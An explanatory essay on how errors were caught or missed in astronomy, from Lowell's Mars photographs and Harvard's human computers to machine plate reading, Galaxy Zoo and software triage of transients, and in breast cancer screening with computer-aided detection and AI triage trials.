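Scientists generally disagreed about what the photographs of Mars showed. Each image of the planet was about the size of a pinhead. Scientific American's *The Latest Photograph of the Planet Mars* notes that this small size had raised doubts about how much detail Lowell's 1907 pictures could hold, but says his newest ones put the canals "beyond a doubt". Sky at Night Magazine concludes that the 1905 plates did not convincingly show canals. In images that small, a row of smudges could look like a line, and viewers who expected a canal could find one.

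Photography removed the artist who might join faint spots into lines, but the images were so blurry and grainy that viewers could still join the spots themselves. Outsiders could in principle catch the mistake, but they had little detail to work with. Lowell's staff had the best access to the plates and good reason to keep quiet. Sheehan (2019), in *Treading Carefully*, recounts that Lowell dismissed Andrew Ellicott Douglass in 1901 for questioning whether markings on Mars and Venus were real. Lampland and two other assistants who arrived in those years stayed loyal and kept their jobs.

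Edward Barnard took better photographs in 1909 with the 40-inch telescope at Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin. Drew Ex Machina's *The Best Images of Mars 1909* (2020) calls the photographs of that year an unambiguous record, free from artistic interpretation, which is much the same claim Lowell had made for his. Some of the most damaging evidence against the canals in 1909 came from a visual observer, Eugène Antoniadi. He used a large telescope near Paris in unusually still air and saw irregular patches where others had drawn lines. The spacecraft Mariner 9 mapped Mars from orbit in 1971 and 1972, and its images showed no canals.

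### Who counted as an astronomer

Photography brought chemists, printers and instrument builders into observatories, and astronomers had to decide what standing to give them. In 1862 the Royal Astronomical Society awarded its gold medal to Warren De la Rue, a stationery manufacturer who photographed the Sun and Moon. *Images of the sun* (Rothermel, 1993) quotes the society's president asking what people of his day would think if the early Royal Society had left it to the spectacle makers to honour Newton for his telescope. British amateurs lost ground as astronomy became more mathematical, but photography remained open to them. In the last third of the nineteenth century, the only amateurs to win awards from the Royal Society were photographers. The American parties sent to observe the 1874 transit of Venus typically had five members, three of them photographers.

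Some enthusiasts expected photography to replace visual observers. Henry Chamberlain Russell, the government astronomer in Sydney, predicted in 1894 that within a very few years "the observer will be displaced altogether". Wolf had defended visual observation in 1886, arguing that cameras and chemicals kept changing while the human eye stayed the same, so astronomers could compare visual observations from any period. Foerster added that a good observer averages out the trembling of an image, while a brief exposure records a single instant of it. Work on the personal equation had weakened Wolf's argument by showing that eyes differ from one person to the next, but he was right that a change of equipment could look like a change in the sky.

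Photography won institutional support. In 1881 Ernest Mouchez, director of the Paris Observatory, sided with Foerster against photographing Venus, but in 1887 he launched the Carte du Ciel, a project to photograph the entire sky from eighteen observatories. According to INAF's *A brief historical account*, each observatory was to take two series of plates, one for a chart of stars down to the 14th magnitude (far too faint for the naked eye) and one for a catalogue.

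Photography still needed an observer at the telescope. The Royal Observatory of Belgium describes the Paris instrument as having one lens for the plate and a second for a person, who used it to track the stars throughout a 30-minute exposure. For the chart, observers exposed each plate three times and shifted it slightly in between, so that every star left a triangle of dots with sides of 0.18 millimetres. Because a speck of dust leaves only one mark, anyone reading the plate could reject most flaws by rule, without judging each dot.

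Other decisions were harder to reduce to rules. International conferences standardised the instruments and procedures, but Lamy, in *The Role of the Conferences and the Bulletin*, found that observers at each site ran into practical problems and used their own experience to adapt the instructions. Bigg, in *Photography and labour history of astrometry*, describes the recruitment of large numbers of unskilled workers, mostly women, to process the plates. "Unskilled" probably describes their rank better than their work. Measuring a plate required them to place a wire on a tiny and sometimes doubtful image, which Fizeau's measurers had failed to do consistently. Harvard gave women a larger part in interpreting its plates.

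The Carte du Ciel divided among several people the judgments that a visual observer had once made alone in a single night. Senior astronomers set the exposures and the standard for an acceptable plate, observers guided the telescope, and measurers decided where the centre of each image lay. Astronomers kept the most authority over what counted as a real object, while their assistants did most of the visual work.

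The project ended in 1970 with the chart incomplete, but its plates remained useful. In the 1990s, IMCCE (2013) reports, astronomers used reference positions from the Hipparcos satellite to recalculate the old measurements, which gave them more accurate positions and let them work out how far stars had moved in almost a century. No one could have done that with drawings. But astronomers still could not recover stars that were too faint for the original exposures.

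## Did Harvard's human computers, and the astronomers after them, correct errors?

At Harvard College Observatory, as in the Carte du Ciel, one group took the plates and another measured them. Harvard's measurers, mostly women, did more to interpret the images than the Carte du Ciel's did. Their job title was *computer*, which then meant a person who calculates. Edward Pickering, a physicist who directed the observatory from 1877 to 1919, built this staff because photography was producing data faster than his astronomers could work through it.

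### Plates in, catalogues out

Observers in Massachusetts and Peru photographed the sky and sent the glass plates to Cambridge. For much of the work they put a prism on the telescope to spread each star's light into a *spectrum*, a band crossed by lines that depend on the gases and temperature of the star's outer layers. One plate could hold over a thousand spectra. A computer placed the plate in a frame lit from behind by a mirror. She identified each star from its position, judged its brightness against stars of known brightness, and sorted its spectrum into a lettered class. Other computers did the arithmetic that turned measurements into catalogue entries.

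Pickering thought an observatory should be run as carefully as a railroad. McEachern and Friedrich (2024), in *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*, quote his view that it could save money by "employing unskilled and therefore inexpensive labor" under careful supervision. The women who worked as computers typically earned 25 cents an hour. Their supervisor, Williamina Fleming, had first worked for Pickering as household help. By 1900 she was hiring and managing the computers, examining plates herself and editing the observatory's publications. She earned $1,500 a year, while male assistants earned $2,500. When she raised the subject of her pay, Pickering told her that it was an excellent salary as women's salaries stood. In Abbott's scheme this was subordination, because the computers read the plates and the director approved the results, often publishing them under his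 own name.

Pickering could not have checked many of the individual readings. Fleming did most of the work for the first catalogue of spectra, which covered 10,351 stars and came out in 1890. Its successor, the Henry Draper Catalogue, gave classes for 225,300 stars in nine volumes published between 1918 and 1924. From 1912 to 1915 Annie Jump Cannon, the computer in charge of it, and her assistants classified about 5,000 stars a month. A supervisor who spent one minute on each star would have needed 3,755 hours, or more than 530 seven-hour days. Pickering died in 1919, with six of the volumes still unpublished. Cannon's judgment alone probably determined the class of most stars in the catalogue.

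### Who noticed, and who could act

Harvard's computers did correct errors, even though Pickering chose them "to work, not to think", as the astronomer Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin, who came to Harvard in the 1920s, later wrote. Fleming found the existing five classes of spectra too crude and devised a longer, lettered set. Cannon then found mistakes in Fleming's set. The features behind classes C, D and E did not show up on later, better photographs, so Cannon dropped those letters. She also put the main classes in the order O, B, A, F, G, K, M, which astronomers still use. The correction took roughly a decade. Cannon had better evidence than Fleming, and she could act on it because she was preparing the next catalogue.

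Second readings of the same plate turned up new objects too. By 1897 the assistants in Peru were marking unusual stars on plates before shipping them, and Fleming complained that they were duplicating her work and getting the credit. Pickering took her side. He told Solon Bailey, who ran the station, that she had to re-examine the plates anyway, because the marks left out the fainter objects, including about half of the peculiar ones. If so, Fleming's reading roughly doubled the number of peculiar objects found, though the estimate comes from one side of a quarrel. Bailey refused to stop his staff from looking. He thought making a first-class plate took more ability than picking out objects by well-known signs, but only the second brought public recognition.

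Antonia Maury, another of the computers, noticed a real difference between stars, but Harvard then ignored it. In 1897 she published a classification of 681 bright northern stars, based on some 4,800 photographs. She sorted their spectra into 22 groups and added a second label for the appearance of their lines. Stars labelled *c* had unusually narrow, sharp lines. Cannon's simpler system, which became Harvard's main scheme, left this label out.

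The Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung worked out what Maury's c label meant in 1905. Distant stars appear to drift across the sky much less over the years than nearby ones. Maury's c stars hardly moved, yet many looked bright, so they had to be remote and extremely luminous. These stars were giants, whose spectral lines are narrow because the gas in their outer layers is thin. Hertzsprung wrote to Pickering in 1908 that ignoring the label was like classing whales with fish. Pickering doubted that Harvard's spectra were sharp enough to support the distinction. His doubt was reasonable, but he could have tested it by comparing several plates of the same star, since blurring by the air changes from night to night.

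In 1922, 25 years after Maury's catalogue, the International Astronomical Union allowed astronomers to add the letter c to a star's class. Nancy Houk of the University of Michigan later reclassified more than 150,000 of Harvard's stars by eye, adding a luminosity label, in volumes published between 1975 and 1999. Harvard's simplification had discarded correct information, which counts against it in any tally of net correction. But it also made classification fast enough to cover 225,300 stars, and few astronomers would have exchanged that catalogue for a more detailed one of 681 stars.

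Fleming's odd lines are a different kind of case, because nobody at the time could have explained them. In October 1896 she measured six unfamiliar lines in the spectrum of Zeta Puppis, a very hot southern star. Pickering announced within days that they came from an element "not yet found in other stars or on earth". In 1897 he changed his mind and assigned them to hydrogen, for a good mathematical reason. Hydrogen's known lines fit the formula

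1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/k²)

where λ is the wavelength, R is a constant and k is a whole number from 3 upwards. The new lines fitted as well if k could also be a number such as 5½ or 6½.

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that the lines came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which in Bohr's theory multiplies R by four. The electron also drops to the fourth energy level instead of the second, so

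1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/n²) = R(1/2² − 1/(n/2)²)

The last expression is Pickering's formula with n/2 in place of k. Even values of n give lines that almost coincide with hydrogen's, and odd values give the lines that Fleming measured. Pickering's arithmetic was right, but he had attributed the lines to the wrong gas.

Alfred Fowler, a British spectroscopist who had produced such lines in the laboratory from a mixture of hydrogen and helium, objected that the measured ratio of the two constants was about 4.0016, when Bohr's theory required exactly 4. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed. When he allowed for its slight movement as the electron circles it, the ratio came out at 4.00163, and Fowler accepted the explanation. McEachern and Friedrich calculate that the wavelengths Harvard published in 1897 would have given 4.0010 or 4.0001, depending on the set used. More checking of those measurements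 would therefore not have settled the question. A new theory and better laboratory data settled it 16 years after Pickering attributed the lines to hydrogen, and two years after Fleming's death in 1911. Physicists call the lines the Pickering series.

Henrietta Leavitt's main discovery was sound, and the mistakes came from the astronomers who used it. She compared photographic plates of the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies, and catalogued 1,777 stars that varied in brightness. In 1908 she noted that the brighter stars in a small group of these took longer to complete a cycle, and in 1912 she published the relation for 25 stars. All the stars in one cloud are at roughly the same distance from Earth, so those that look brighter really are brighter. An astronomer can therefore time the cycle of such a star, called a Cepheid, to learn its true brightness, then compare that with how bright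 it looks to work out its distance. Other astronomers used the relation to measure distances, while Leavitt spent much of her time on standards of stellar brightness. For more than thirty years they treated two kinds of Cepheid as one, until Walter Baade separated them in 1952, which roughly doubled the estimated distances to other galaxies.

Senior astronomers sometimes delayed a correction that a junior had already made. In her 1925 thesis at Harvard, Cecilia Payne (later Payne-Gaposchkin) found that stars contain vastly more hydrogen and helium than anything else. Henry Norris Russell, the leading American authority on what stars are made of, told her this was impossible, and she wrote that the result was almost certainly not real. Russell reached her original conclusion by another method in 1929.

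Milton Humason, who started at Mount Wilson Observatory in California as a mule driver and then a janitor, told a similar story about Harlow Shapley. Schechner and Sliski (2016) repeat it in *The Scientific and Historical Value of Annotations on Astronomical Photographic Plates*. Shapley let Humason study plates of the Andromeda nebula, and Humason marked several objects he thought might be Cepheids. Shapley said they could not be, because the nebula belonged to our own galaxy, and rubbed out the marks with his handkerchief. Four or five years later, Edwin Hubble found a Cepheid there and used it to show that Andromeda is a separate galaxy. Nobody can check Humason's account because the marks are gone.

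Marks on other plates have survived. Adriaan van Maanen thought he had measured spiral nebulae rotating so fast that they had to be small and close, and Shapley took this as proof that they lay inside the Milky Way. The plates van Maanen marked between 1915 and 1923 have since helped astronomers and historians find where his errors began.

A more receptive senior astronomer could act on a junior's observation within a day. In 1949 the Harvard astronomer Bart Bok and his student Vainu Bappu were examining a plate when an undergraduate, Gordon Newkirk, dropped in and noticed a trail that looked to him like an asteroid. Bok looked again and saw that it was a comet. He and Bappu confirmed it with two more plates the next night.

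### The computers who copied each other

A second reading is most useful when the second person has not seen the first answer. The British *Nautical Almanac* depended on this more than a century before Harvard's catalogues. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, published it from 1767 so that sailors could find their longitude from the Moon's position among the stars. One wrong digit could put a ship's calculated position off by 60 miles. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which "comparers" oversaw the computers. According to Mary Croarken in *Resurrection*, the bulletin of the Computer Conservation Society, two people calculated each month's tables at home, following Maskelyne's written rules, and posted the results to him. He passed them to the comparer, who looked for discrepancies.

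One person calculated the Moon's position for noon, and the other, the "anti-computer", calculated it for midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and subtracted each value from the next, then did the same with the results, six times in all. For a quantity that changes smoothly, the final numbers are close to zero or vary smoothly. A mistake of one unit in a single entry changes seven consecutive final numbers, by 1, −6, 15, −20, 15, −6 and 1. The comparer could see the error magnified twentyfold and tell from the pattern which entry was wrong.

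In 1770 a comparer called Malachy Hitchens noticed that the tables from two computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, were too much alike. Both lived in London and went to the same coffee house, and they had been copying each other's work, which made their agreement worthless as a check. If two computers each get one entry in a hundred wrong and work separately, they will both be wrong about the same entry only about once in 10,000, and they will seldom write down the same wrong figure. If one copies the other, the comparer sees no disagreement and all the original errors get through. Maskelyne dismissed both men and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused Hitchens. From then on he tried to choose pairs who lived far apart.

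Having people work separately does not catch errors in the rules and reference tables they share. The comparer therefore recalculated some typical values, and Maskelyne compared each year's almanac with its French counterpart. Harvard had no equally strict routine for classifying stars. Its plates also carried ink marks from earlier readers, so later readers could not always examine them independently.

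### Machines that read the plates

People continued to do this kind of work after calculating machines arrived. Daston argues in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that the machines changed how large calculating projects were organised and may even have increased the number of people involved. The tedious work passed to other people, who now had to keep their attention on a machine. People went on reading plates by eye for longer, until the 1970s, when machines such as COSMOS in Edinburgh began measuring them.

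A plate-scanning machine passed a spot of light over the glass and recorded how much came through at each point. A computer program then looked for dark patches and measured their position, size and shape. The Automated Photographic Measuring machine in Cambridge scanned 185 plates of the southern sky, and by 1990 its users had a catalogue of about two million galaxies. Instead of measuring every object themselves, they checked samples by eye and estimated that the catalogue contained 90 to 95% of the galaxies it should have, and that 5 to 10% of its entries were stars or merged images.

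The earlier counts covered about a million galaxies, which Donald Shane and Carl Wirtanen of Lick Observatory had spent years counting by eye. In the 1980s Margaret Geller and colleagues argued that differences between plates and between the two counters had created some of the apparent clustering. The machine applied the same rule to every plate. Its results showed more clustering over very large distances than the leading theory of the time predicted, and later surveys found the same. But the machine could also repeat the same error two million times, so the sample checks were important.

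By then electronic detectors were replacing plates, and astronomers could run source-finding software directly on the images. The best known, SExtractor, came out in 1996. It estimates the brightness of the background sky, finds groups of neighbouring pixels that are brighter by a set amount, and splits groups that appear to be overlapping objects. A neural network trained on simulated images then classifies each object as a star or a galaxy. The astronomer sets the thresholds. If the detection threshold is too high, the program misses faint galaxies, and if it splits groups too readily, it reports one large spiral as a cluster of small objects. Someone who looks at the image can see at once that a spiral has been split, but a missed galaxy has no catalogue entry to check.

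Harvard later started digitising its collection of more than 500,000 plates. The ink marks on them hid stars from the scanner, so technicians photographed the marks and then cleaned them off. Schechner and Sliski estimate that about a fifth of the plates had historically significant marks. They asked astronomers and historians about the marks, and all 25 who replied saw some value in them. Most of their reasons for keeping the marks were scientific, such as checking whether an earlier reader had used the wrong reference star.

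### Galaxy Zoo

Software could find galaxies well before it could reliably tell a spiral galaxy from an elliptical one. In 2007 astronomers launched Galaxy Zoo, which put about 900,000 images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey online and asked the public to sort them. Within about a year, more than 100,000 volunteers had made 40 million classifications, an average of over 40 per galaxy. Each volunteer answered without seeing the others' answers, so the classifications had the independence that Keach and Robbins destroyed.

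Each galaxy received so many answers that one careless volunteer made little difference, but if most volunteers made the same mistake, adding more of them would only make the false result look more certain. The volunteers reported more spirals turning anticlockwise than clockwise, which would have been a surprising discovery about the universe if true. Land and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo: the large-scale spin statistics of spiral galaxies*, describe how the team tested this by showing volunteers mirror images of some galaxies. A real excess would have switched direction in the mirrored images. The volunteers still reported too many anticlockwise spirals, so the error came from human perception or the design of the website. After the researchers corrected for it, about 37,000 spirals showed no preferred direction.

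The volunteers also found things nobody had asked them to look for. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, noticed a strange blue smudge beside a galaxy and asked about it on the project's forum. It was a huge cloud of gas, lit by radiation from the galaxy's centre, which has since faded. The form that volunteers filled in had no option for such an object, but she was able to report it because she could see the whole image and knew where to send a question.

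The volunteers' answers then became training data. By 2023, neural networks trained on them had produced detailed classifications for 8.7 million galaxies, far more than people could have handled. In some versions of the project, software chose the galaxies it would learn most from and sent those to volunteers. This uses people's time efficiently, but they no longer see a broad sample of the sky, so someone like van Arkel has fewer chances to notice something odd in a picture that the software classifies easily.

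### Confirming what software selects

In searches for exploding stars, astronomers confirm candidates that software finds. The software subtracts an old image of a patch of sky from a new one, leaving either real changes or artefacts, such as the residue of two badly aligned images. In early searches, people had to look at huge numbers of artefacts. Goldstein and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Transient Identification in the Dark Energy Survey*, trained a classifier to remove them, which cut the number of candidates for people to inspect by a factor of 13.4. To test it, the team planted artificial supernovae in the images. The classifier lost only 1% of them, most of them very faint. Without the planted supernovae, the people inspecting candidates could not have known what they were missing.

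In *The impact of human expert visual inspection on the discovery of strong gravitational lenses*, Rojas and colleagues (2023) tested how well astronomers confirm lenses by eye. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant one into arcs or a ring. The study gave 55 people 1,489 images to judge, some of which contained real or simulated lenses. The participants were very good at spotting bright, clear rings and rarely gave a high score to a galaxy that was not a lens, but they usually missed faint or small arcs. Individuals differed a great deal, and experience, confidence and academic position did not explain the differences. Averaging the scores of six or more people who worked independently largely removed the effect of these differences.

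These reviewers had high specificity, but their sensitivity depended heavily on how obvious the lens was. They are therefore useful for removing false alarms from a list but much less useful for recovering faint lenses, and they never see lenses that the software has already rejected. Seniority did not predict who would judge well, which weakens the case for giving a survey's most senior member the casting vote. The experiment did not test whether people judge differently when they can see a machine's score.

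Some surveys have now also automated most of the confirming. Astronomers using the Zwicky Transient Facility in California try to identify every bright supernova it can detect, and for years they looked through its candidates daily to choose which should get a spectrum, the measurement that shows what kind of explosion it is. Rehemtulla and colleagues (2024), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot*, trained a neural network to make that choice. It found every bright supernova in the test data and was about an hour faster than people on average. In October 2023 it selected 296 objects in real time, and 93% were genuine. The other 7%, about 21 objects, risked wasting some telescope time, a small drawback compared with the benefit of ending the daily inspection.

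ATLAS, a network of telescopes that watches for dangerous asteroids and also finds supernovae, still uses human inspectors, but software now screens detections first. The software, described in *The ATLAS Virtual Research Assistant* (Stevance and colleagues, 2025), ranks new detections by how likely they are to be real and to lie outside our galaxy. It updates the ranking as more observations come in, discards the worst candidates and passes the most promising to the inspectors. This reduced the inspectors' workload by 85%, and the survey lost less than 0.08% of its opportunities to follow up an object.

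Software can also help decide when a person should check a classification. Stoppa and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, gave Google's Gemini model 15 labelled examples from each of three surveys. The model then distinguished real changes from artefacts with about 93% accuracy and explained each answer. The researchers also had it rate the coherence of its explanations. Answers with low ratings were more often wrong, so a survey could send those to an astronomer. An astronomer who receives only these cases will not see wrong answers whose explanations the model rated as coherent.

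People still play a larger part in searches for gravitational lenses in images from Europe's Euclid space telescope. Walmsley and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A*, report 497 candidates from less than half a percent of the planned survey. Neural networks made the first selection, volunteers inspected it, and experts graded what was left. The team then modelled each system to see whether a lens could produce the image, which gave them a physical test as well as another opinion. They rated 250 candidates as near certain, 243 of them new.

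The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025. Its designers planned for up to ten million alerts a night, each reporting something that has moved or changed in brightness. A person who spent one second on each alert would need 116 days without sleep to check one night's alerts. Software services called brokers therefore sort them, and astronomers write the filters that decide which ones they will see. Astronomers also choose which objects to observe with other telescopes, and these new observations can show that the software was wrong.

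## Do radiologists still catch errors when a computer also reads the scan?

Doctors who screen women for breast cancer can count some of the cancers they miss, because an overlooked tumour will usually grow until the woman or her doctor notices it. They call a cancer found between two screening rounds an *interval cancer*. Some interval cancers were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the scan, but a programme that overlooks more cancers will generally have more of them. Researchers can link scans to cancer registries to compare the interval cancer rates of radiologists who work with and without a computer.

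In breast cancer screening, a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Often only four to seven in every thousand women screened have cancer. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan (*single reading*). European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read the same scan separately. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, cite evidence that the second reader raises the number of cancers found by 5 to 17%. The second radiologist reads independently, as Maskelyne's second computer was meant to. But double reading also doubles the labour on scans that are nearly all normal, as Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. Programmes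 short of radiologists have therefore looked for a machine to take over some of the reading.

### Read first, then look at the marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was the first software to read scans alongside radiologists in ordinary clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mammograms in 1998. CAD puts one kind of mark on tiny specks of calcium and another on lumps or distorted tissue. Radiologists were supposed to judge the scan before looking at the marks. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) explain in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* that the FDA required this order for digital mammograms, and that radiologists were not to drop a finding because the software hadn't marked it. If radiologists followed these rules, CAD could add findings to their independent reading but not remove any.

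Freer and Ulissey published the most encouraging early test in 2001. Radiologists at a breast centre in Texas read the mammograms of 12,860 women and recorded a decision before and after seeing the software's marks. The marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, an increase of 19.5%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told a radiology meeting that no other new technology had raised the centre's detection rate by 20% at one time. The software by itself had marked 40 of the 49 cancers, so it was about as sensitive as the radiologists but missed different cancers. The marks also raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%, which meant roughly 154 more recalls, or 19 for each extra cancer.

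The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks. Azavedo and colleagues give an average of two false marks per examination and 400 false marks for every true one, and most of the true ones fall on cancers that the radiologist has already seen. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) considers the most optimistic case, in which CAD adds 20% to detection. For every 1,000 women, CAD would then reveal one cancer that the radiologist had missed, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. After the first reading, the radiologist's remaining judgment consisted almost entirely of dismissing marks, and its value depended on recognizing the one that revealed a missed cancer.

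### Why the early gains disappeared

Later studies of everyday practice found little or no benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes how early enthusiasm for computer-aided detection (CAD) faded after studies such as a 2007 one by Fenton and colleagues, which covered 222,135 women at 43 American clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by almost a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity seemed to improve, from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out chance. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found, compared with the 19 recalls in Texas.

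Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women, and checked cancer registries for diagnoses over the following year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be chance, and specificity was nearly the same. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience with CAD does not explain it.

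The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read some scans with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD more for difficult scans. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lump abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it. This is a form of automation bias, which the rule that radiologists read the scan first was meant to prevent. Neither of the large studies recorded whether radiologists had finished their own reading before they looked at CAD's marks.

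Early research made CAD look better than it was, partly because cancers were common in the selected scans used for testing. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, a 2003 experiment, tested 19 radiologists on 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had originally missed. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2%, and wrongly recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%. That was about two extra false alarms per extra cancer found. If the same changes occurred in a population where five women in a thousand have cancer, there would be about 140 per extra cancer. This is a rough estimate because missed cancers are harder than average to detect, but it is close to the 157 that Fenton and colleagues estimated from real clinics. The calculation is the same as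 for net correction, with the computer as the reviewer and the radiologist as the one being corrected.

Freer and Ulissey avoided that problem by studying ordinary patients, but their radiologists knew that the software's marks were coming and may have done the first reading less carefully than they would have without CAD. Any cancer they missed as a result, and then found with the software's help, would have counted as a gain for CAD. The study could not detect this effect because it compared two decisions made by the same person a minute apart. Comparing clinics with and without CAD can detect it. Results also varied between hospitals that used the same method. *Screening mammograms* (2006), a similar test on 21,349 mammograms, reported that CAD added 8 cancers to the 105 found without it, a gain of 7.6%.

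CAD was also best at marking specks of calcium, which it did very reliably. These specks are often the sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become dangerous. Lehman and colleagues found more of these growths with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 women, against 0.9 without it), but no more invasive cancers. In a commentary quoted by Pillar, Fenton offered an explanation more favorable to CAD: digital images may have improved radiologists' reading so much that they outweighed whatever CAD had once added.

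Clinics went on using CAD. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to cover it, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the 2003 rate as $19.13 per examination, of which only $3.31 was for the radiologist's work in judging the marks and the rest was for running the software. The switch to digital images must have helped too, since clinics no longer had to scan film. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues put the national cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

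By the end of 2017, Medicare's billing code for a screening mammogram included computer-aided detection (CAD) "when performed", according to a notice from HHS, the US health department. Clinics therefore no longer earned extra for using it. Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that also runs hospitals, states in a payment guide last revised in 2022 that CAD adds no clinically significant benefit, and that Medicare covers it.

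European programmes asked whether CAD could replace the second radiologist. In a British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD and a pair of readers without it examined the same women's scans. Azavedo and colleagues report the results for 28,204 women. The pair found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women and the single reader with CAD found 7.02, with recall rates of 3.4% and 3.9%. On those figures, a programme could use one reader instead of two, with about 140 extra recalls. But the two methods agreed on only 170 of the 227 cancers that either found, and each caught nearly 30 that the other missed. A programme that replaced the second reader with CAD would therefore have missed about as many cancers, but some would have been different ones. Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to say that the methods were equally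 accurate, partly because follow-up was incomplete and the single readers were all experienced.

### One radiologist, two or none

Current AI systems learn from large collections of mammograms instead of searching for features a programmer specified. They mark suspicious areas and give the whole scan a risk score. A screening programme can use this score for *triage*, in which the score determines how many people look at each scan. Trials in Sweden (MASAI), Spain (AITIC) and Britain (EDITH) have divided the work differently.

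| Trial | Scans the AI scores as low risk | Other scans | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, with AI | Two radiologists, with AI | Different women, two radiologists without AI |
| AITIC | Nobody | Two radiologists, with AI | The same women, two radiologists without AI |
| EDITH, AI as second reader | One expert, then AI | One expert, then AI | Different women, two experts without AI |
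| EDITH, AI triage | At least one expert | At least one expert | Different women, two experts without AI |

The MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary mammography screening, has the strongest results so far. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. According to earlier reports from the trial, summarised in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%.

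There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88, though the data are compatible with ratios from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. It showed that, but not that AI-supported screening was better. A commentator quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* took the lower number of invasive, large and aggressive interval tumours as a sign that AI catches cancers earlier. The counts are consistent with that (75 invasive interval cancers against 89, for example), but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

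Sensitivity here means the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore would not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them early may have saved some lives, but a few might never have harmed the women who had them, and detecting a harmless cancer raises measured sensitivity as much as detecting a lethal one.

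In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every scan and people still decided whom to recall. The trial measured the combined effect of the AI's sorting, its marks, and one or two human readers. Because women were randomly assigned, this combination very likely caused the improvement. But no group had AI without a radiologist, so the overall comparison can't show how many cancers the single readers of low-risk scans caught after the AI had scored those scans as probably harmless. The headline figures would be consistent with these readers being essential or with their review being a formality.

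*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on AITIC, a study of 31,301 women in Spain. In its AI pathway, scans that the AI scored as low risk were treated as normal and no one read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Reading workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The study did not show, as the researchers had hoped, that recalls would stay within a set margin of the usual rate. Still, these figures imply about 7 extra recalls per extra cancer detected, a far better ratio than CAD's. Both increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. Detection and recall hardly changed with tomosynthesis, which images the breast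 in thin slices.

AITIC is better suited than MASAI to measuring what the absent radiologists would have contributed, because two radiologists also read all the same scans in the usual way. Each cancer they found among the scans the AI had set aside is a correction the AI pathway would have lost. The overall rise in detection hides these losses because it is what remains after subtracting them from the remaining readers' gains from the AI's marks. Cancers missed by both pathways can't be counted until they turn up later. The researchers wanted more work on the legal and safety issues of leaving scans unread by radiologists.

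A Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss made the same kind of count using 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations that radiologists had already read. Using AI to choose which scans people should see could have cut their reading by about 70%, but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The 2.7% is the closest estimate in this research of the benefit of having people read low-risk scans. Whether that benefit justifies the work depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time.

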